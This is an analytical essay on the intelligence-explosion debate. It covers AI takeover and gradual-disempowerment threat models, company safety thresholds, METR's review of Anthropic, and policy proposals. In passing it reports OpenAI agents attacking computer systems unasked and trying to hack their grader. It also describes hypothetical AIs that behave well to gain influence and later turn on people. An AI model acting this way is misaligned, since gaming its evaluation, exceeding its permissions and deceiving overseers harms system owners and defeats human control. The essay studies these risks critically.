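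Christiano thinks AI research could soon take off as mathematics did in 2026. He said that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning did the same (Scott, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power. Those differences weaken the comparison considerably, since work on a proof isn't held up by training runs. But companies are putting far more money into automating AI research than into mathematics.

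The rest of his argument is about control. Training rewards an AI for getting high scores, which is different from trying to help. As research gets harder for people to follow, they will have to rely on AI to check other AI. If a fast explosion makes the systems uncontrollable partway through, developers may be unable to stop, because rivals could steal the technology.

Christiano's estimates show that he doesn't think speed alone would guarantee catastrophe. He told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow, and that the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply roughly a 30 percent chance of takeover once superintelligence exists. The implied chance is probably higher, because his takeover estimate allows for companies slowing down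 and his superintelligence estimate doesn't.

These are one expert's judgments rather than measurements. The evidence that development has sped up is stronger than the evidence that it will produce superintelligence within a year, and the chance of losing control afterwards is even harder to estimate. Christiano also expects progress to slow eventually, but sees no evidence that it will in the next four years.

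### Losing control a little at a time

Christiano had described a slower route to disaster in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. It requires neither an explosion nor one AI that outsmarts everyone:

1. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure.
2. Those measures only roughly match what people want.
3. As AI gets better at raising the measures, the mismatch does more harm.
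4. Companies and governments come to depend on these systems, and people gradually lose the ability to change direction.

A police force could use AI to reduce reported crime, for example, and the system might find it easier to discourage victims from reporting than to prevent crime. Somebody would probably notice today, but that would be harder if AI also wrote the news, advised the officials and ran the surveys. In this account, AI's ability to persuade people that things are going well improves faster than its ability to make them go well.

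The essay also describes how slow growth in AI capability could still end in a sudden loss of control. Some systems may learn that cooperating is a good way to gain influence, and behave well for as long as that works. A war or a large technical failure could then cause many of them to malfunction or turn against people at the same time, after society has become too dependent on them to switch them off.

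Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extended the gradual version in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. The changes also reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them and less reason to listen to voters, and its policies may then help the companies replace more workers.

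People could hand over most of their decisions to AI without any AI plotting against them or any single year looking dangerous. If they handed over 5 percent of their remaining decisions every year, they would give up half in about 14 years and 90 percent in about 45. The same thing could happen sooner with faster AI progress, and slower progress protects people only if they use the extra time.

Voters could use that time to tax AI companies and reserve important decisions for people, but Kulveit and his co-authors argue that anyone who limits their use of AI is at a disadvantage against competitors who don't. A company that keeps human managers may lose to one that replaces them, and countries face similar pressure.

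It is hard to test how much institutions' treatment of people depends on needing them. Many states that live on oil revenue are unresponsive to their citizens, which fits the argument. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, and pensioners have considerable political influence in many countries even though they no longer work. Existing laws and habits can protect people for a while, but we don't know whether they would last if almost nobody's work were needed, because no society has been in that position.

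### Money spent on an explosion that doesn't come

Investors could also lose money if AI improves more slowly than they expected, even if it keeps improving. Suppose a company borrows to build data centers that will pay for themselves only if its revenue triples every year for three years, reaching 27 times its starting level. If revenue instead grows by 50 percent a year, which would be very fast in most industries, it reaches only about 3.4 times its starting level. The company would then owe the same debt with an eighth of the revenue it had planned on.

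AI companies are vulnerable to slow revenue growth because investors, rather than customers, have paid for most of their spending, as Cunningham and colleagues found. Fast technical progress may not bring in enough income to repay loans if customers are slow to adopt AI or if competition pushes down its price. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that progress had doubled.

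A bust could hurt people who never invested in AI, through pension funds, banks and lost jobs. It would still be a different kind of disaster from extinction, because economies recover. The telecommunications bust after 2000 ruined many investors, but internet traffic kept growing and later companies used the cables laid during the boom. An AI bust would also slow chip purchases, which would weaken any part of the self-improvement loop that depends on them.

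### What else has to be true

In response to METR's finding that the pace had doubled, Mowshowitz warned that full recursive self-improvement would be "likely to cause everyone to die" if it arrives as quickly as a simple extrapolation implies, while allowing that it might go well. METR's measurements support at most the part about speed. Concluding that everyone would likely die also requires premises about the systems' goals, their power and people's ability to stop them.

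Luuk lists the conditions needed for a fast takeoff to become a fast catastrophe. A superintelligent system must exist. It must already have the knowledge it needs, or acquire it quickly. It must then quickly use that knowledge to gain control over something dangerous, and the knowledge and control together must be enough to cause a catastrophe. Finally, the system must misuse that ability. An intelligence explosion directly supplies only the first condition. The others depend on how long experiments take, what people let AI operate and whether its goals are acceptable.

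The conditions for catastrophe are easier to meet in some settings than in others. An AI that needs a new biological weapon may have to wait months for laboratory work, but it needs no new discovery if a poorly protected computer system already controls something that could cause a catastrophe. A less intelligent AI could also do great harm if people gave it enough control, so catastrophe doesn't require fast growth.

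| Fear | Growth it requires | Does AI need the wrong goals? | Why people can't easily correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project dominates the world | Fast | No, if its owners want to dominate | Everyone else is too far behind |
| Superintelligence kills everyone | Any that reaches superintelligence | Yes | The first failure is fatal |
| People gradually lose influence | Any, including incremental | Slightly wrong goals are enough | Institutions depend on the systems |
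| Investors lose their money | Slower than they paid for | No | The money is already spent |

The premises can also undermine each other. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI with goals of its own would have good reason not to improve itself unless it could solve the alignment problem. He reasons that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reason that superhuman AI threatens people, because it might want something else and be strong enough to get it.

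This is a good objection to the scenario in which a rogue AI escapes and immediately redesigns itself. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion inside a company, where people order the next model and current systems do the work they are assigned. An AI might also solve alignment for its own purposes, or accept the risk because a rival system is about to overtake it. Salib says doom doesn't require self-improvement, since people could build a dangerous superintelligence without AI's help, but that in most accounts self-improvement adds substantially to the risk.

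### If an explosion is less likely

If an intelligence explosion is less likely than Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought, extinction may be less likely too. Thorstad, who doubts that growth would keep accelerating, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that anyone who argues for extinction risk without an explosion has more to prove. Slower growth would give rivals time to compete and people time to react, so it is harder to show that one AI would come to rule the world.

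Less powerful systems would also be less able to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's potential. Thorstad points out that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of that. Showing that AI could cause a financial crash or misfire some missiles is therefore not enough to establish an existential risk. If the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually pose it, and later generations may be better able to deal with them.

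The usual answer to the claim that slower growth removes the danger is that the danger comes from AI surpassing people, however long that takes. Harms adds that a takeover doesn't require one dominant system. Several could improve in parallel, and a scenario in the book by Yudkowsky and Soares has thousands of them waiting until an attack would succeed. These arguments don't rebut the weaker claim that slower growth reduces the danger.

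Doubts about an intelligence explosion lower someone's estimate of the danger more if they think an explosion would add more risk. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent with an explosion and 10 percent without. If they consider an explosion as likely as not, the total risk is 25 percent. If Thorstad persuades them that the chance of an explosion is only 10 percent, the total falls to 13 percent. It can't fall below 10 percent without another argument. For someone who puts the risk at 95 percent in both cases, doubts about an explosion don't change the total.

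Thorstad's point about distance has weakened since he published it in 2024. AI development has sped up, and even steady exponential growth at recent rates could produce extremely capable systems within a couple of decades. A person can now reject the intelligence explosion and still expect to face the problem of controlling superhuman AI. It is still reasonable to ask, as Thorstad does, for a detailed account of how such systems would overpower everyone, especially from people who call that outcome nearly certain.

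## How companies, campaigners and governments use claims about growth

People who make claims about how fast AI will improve are usually also asking for something. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's abilities were growing exponentially while Congress could take several years to act. He wanted the American government to require outside testing of the most powerful models and to be able to block the release of dangerous ones. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

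That argument needs only steady exponential growth. If capability doubles every year and a law takes three years to pass, models will be eight times as capable when the law takes effect as when lawmakers began work on it.

By September, Amodei was claiming in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

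This time Amodei asked companies to slow down. His plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

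Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the danger. That is plausible, but the benefit depends on companies spending the time on safety.

Anthropic told investors something different in its S-1, the disclosure document that American law requires before a first public share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, because the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unilaterally. Yet Anthropic also warns in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.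 A company can consistently believe that a race is dangerous and that losing it would be worse, but its call for a slowdown then depends on what its competitors do.

### The September paper

Two weeks after Amodei's essay, 22 people published a joint warning to governments, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026). It argues that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were writing in a personal capacity.

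The paper argues that although only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, one company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reached that level. To estimate what those researchers would achieve, it uses the returns parameter r, with central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that if AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, fitting a year of today's progress into about five weeks.

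The result is very sensitive to r. If everything else in Jones's equation stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes nearly three times as long with an r of 1.2 as with an r of 1.9, and it never happens if r is 1 or less. Most of the software estimates described earlier had ranges that extended below 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues are more cautious than one might expect from the headline figure. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they call the evidence preliminary and an explosion far from certain, and that they think shortages of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs could prevent one. But they also warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Their case for acting now therefore depends on an explosion being possible, not on it being the most likely outcome.

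They ask governments for three kinds of action:

- **Find out what is happening.** Put auditors inside the leading companies, and require reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving and how companies divide their research spending.
- **Prepare to control it.** Set safety requirements and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, build the means to shut down dangerous experiments, and develop ways to verify international agreements.
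- **Prepare society.** Write emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological attacks, mass unemployment and loss of control, and make sure that citizens and courts can detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

Campaigners use similar claims to argue for stronger measures. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, published the best-known call for a pause. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, the institute tells the public that such an explosion may be near, but concedes that companies have an incentive to create hype.

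| Speaker | Main audience | Claim about growth | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | American policymakers | Exponential | Mandatory testing |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI companies and governments | Accelerating since the summer | A coordinated slowdown |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Governments | Could accelerate enough to fit years into months | Reporting, limits and emergency plans |
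| Anthropic, in its S-1 | Investors | Self-improvement decides who wins | Money |
| Future of Life Institute | The public | An explosion may be near | A pause |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Policymakers | Effects on society take decades, however fast AI improves | Resilience |

### A threshold at twice the earlier pace

Anthropic has also written a claim about growth into its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of the policy's thresholds concerns "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic crosses it when two conditions hold:

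1. The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to extra computing power or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced an update to this threshold. The public version also said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it said the speedup might plausibly have passed two already.

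METR, which saw the private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment, which put the pace at about twice the old one, to mean that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

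METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, from February. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but judged the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had used a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

Reasonable people can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. The second condition is just as open to dispute. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused only 44 percent of the acceleration, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.4 times its old level.

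The words "expects" and "plausibly" lower the burden of proof. This makes sense for an early warning, because taking precautions too late could be worse than taking some extra ones after a false alarm. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it can change them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will rewrite the threshold or ignore the event. He also expects companies to take precautions with an obviously risky model even if it stays below the threshold.

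If the law limited the pace of AI progress, the same dispute would end up in court. Suppose the limit were 1.5 times the earlier pace. Anthropic would exceed it according to METR's main estimate of 1.9, but not according to the estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers. A company facing penalties would argue for the lower figure, and could also put less effort into the tests the regulator used.

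Another weakness of a threshold on pace is that it never triggers if growth is steady. A company whose models kept improving at their previous exponential rate for 20 years could build something far beyond human ability without crossing it. A regulator can use such a threshold to detect that there is less time than expected, but would still need separate limits based on what the models can do.

### Alarm as advertising

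Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) criticized the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration in the week that the company's shares were due to begin trading. Salvaggio pointed out that METR's most useful evidence was secret and that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also argued that the tests behind the headline figure have answers a computer can check, the kind that recent training methods reward. Better scores on such tests don't show that AI is gaining the other abilities it would need to keep improving itself.

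He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. A company's agents run on the same model, and he suspects that without new input they would converge on the same ideas. He cites the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which kept going after their approach had failed.

His point about the "self" is good because the word hides how much people, chips and outside data contribute. He is also right about checkable tests, but METR had limited its claim to well-specified tasks for that reason. His suggestion that METR lacks independence is weaker. He says Anthropic "commissioned" the assessment, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR says it took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR also controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic did control what the public could read, and METR quotes the company's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information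 "that could accelerate other AI developers". That would be a sensible reason for secrecy even if the redacted evidence was weak, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts the evidence.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is similarly suspicious of Amodei's call for a slowdown. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and had boasted of a $30 trillion potential market when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for the race. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of those rivals, responded favorably. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

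When people stand to gain from making a claim, the fact that they make it is weaker evidence for it, but that doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a company would have a 90 percent chance of announcing that AI was speeding up its research if this were true, and a 60 percent chance if it weren't. Someone who thought the claim 50 percent likely before the announcement should think it 60 percent likely afterwards. The announcement would be a reason to believe the claim less only if the company were more likely to make it when it was false.

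The theory that companies raise alarm as advertising makes some predictions that fail. In August, Anthropic published a more modest account of its acceleration than the one it gave METR in private, which would be unlikely if it wanted to exaggerate. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, too. Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate to investors, who pay for growth, and reasons to understate when a high figure would cross its own threshold, so its statements to each audience need checking for a different kind of bias.

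A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its essays are. Stan reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after its agents' attack, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. Anthropic gave up some secrecy by letting evaluators examine internal data, but it has not slowed down unilaterally. Even a completely sincere company could be wrong about the growth curve, and outsiders need the data to check.

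### What AI researchers expect

Asking researchers in general is one way to avoid relying on companies with a stake in the answer, but only some researchers have thought much about the question, and their answers depend on its wording. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but not on when it would come, and the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

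The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some of the people they invited through papers on recursive self-improvement or recommendations from earlier participants. People who think the idea is silly were probably less likely to spend an hour discussing it. The split between companies and universities may exist because company researchers see unreleased models, or because they have money and careers invested in rapid progress.

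The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But if each round is faster and brings a larger gain, growth is faster than exponential, so two participants could have accepted the same definition while imagining very different futures.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of them to judge the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. Just over half gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, compared with about half in a 2016 version of the survey.

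That question assumes that AI already does nearly all of the research, so someone who expected this to take a century could still call the argument likely. The answers also barely changed over seven years, even as language models went from a curiosity to a mass product, which suggests that many respondents were judging an abstract argument rather than following the evidence. All three sets of answers predate the acceleration of 2026.

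### How people misjudge exponential growth

Most people are bad at extending an exponential curve in their heads. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants series of exponentially growing numbers and asked them to estimate later values. It was common for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

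Mistaking exponential growth for linear growth can affect policy. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that Americans tended to think Covid-19 spread linearly, and that correcting this increased their support for restrictions. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people judged growth more accurately from doubling times than from percentage rates. Most participants underestimated how many infections a measure would prevent, but the typical participant correctly estimated how much time it would gain.

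By that standard, "an extra year or two" describes the benefit of slowing AI down more clearly than a percentage would. But this research only shows that people underestimate growth when it really is exponential. The experiments gave participants a curve, while the curve for AI is still in dispute. Someone who has learned to distrust linear forecasts may also extend an exponential too far, as the admirers of von Foerster's population formula did. The bias is therefore a reason to calculate instead of guessing, but it doesn't support either side.

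### Policies for fast growth and slow growth

People who expect acceleration want limits that take effect early, because waiting for clear evidence becomes riskier as growth speeds up. The table shows how capable AI would be when a law took effect, assuming the law took two years to pass. Capability starts at 100 and initially grows by 10 a year, and the hyperbolic curve has a p of 2.

| Lawmakers begin when capability reaches | Level when the law takes effect, exponential growth | Level when the law takes effect, hyperbolic growth |
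|---|---|---|
| 200 | 244 | 333 |
| 400 | 489 | 2,000 |
| 800 | 977 | Already infinite |

The two-year delay always makes the same 22 percent difference under exponential growth, but under hyperbolic growth, lawmakers who start at the third point are too late. Real growth wouldn't reach infinity, but a response that works for one curve could still fail completely for the other.

Early limits have drawbacks if growth turns out to be slow. They delay useful products and can protect the companies already in the lead. Rules written too soon may also address the wrong danger, which is why Amodei supported only transparency laws, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, until 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, prefer resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. They argue that restricting AI to a few companies would be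 dangerous because a failure at one of them could affect everyone. However, resilience takes time to build and would help least in a sudden intelligence explosion.

Some measures make sense whether progress is exponential or incremental, and Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times is one of the easiest. If each generation keeps taking a year, an annual safety audit covers them all. If generations shorten to three months, an annual audit covers only one in four, and the reported times would show this early enough to change the schedule. The reports should include models that a company uses only internally, since 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at research to themselves. Almost all of the 25 favored more transparency, although they disagreed about fixed limits.

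Regulators could also see what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A confidential disclosure to a regulator would be less confrontational and would address Anthropic's stated worry about helping competitors.

Emergency planning doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect very rapid technological change even if AI never improves itself and computing power soon stops growing. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organization RAND recommends the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop. RAND's suggestions include crisis plans, better information for decision-makers, and technology for verifying agreements.

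The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, combined the two approaches in a speech on November 30, 2026. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham treats a sudden change as possible, but almost everything in the proposed compact would be useful without one.

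Limits on the speed of AI development and agreements to slow it down are harder to justify if growth is incremental, so governments may reasonably wait for better evidence before adopting them. They have less reason to delay developing ways to enforce such measures. No country can safely slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have done the same, and inspectors, secure records of chip use and trust between governments could take years to establish.
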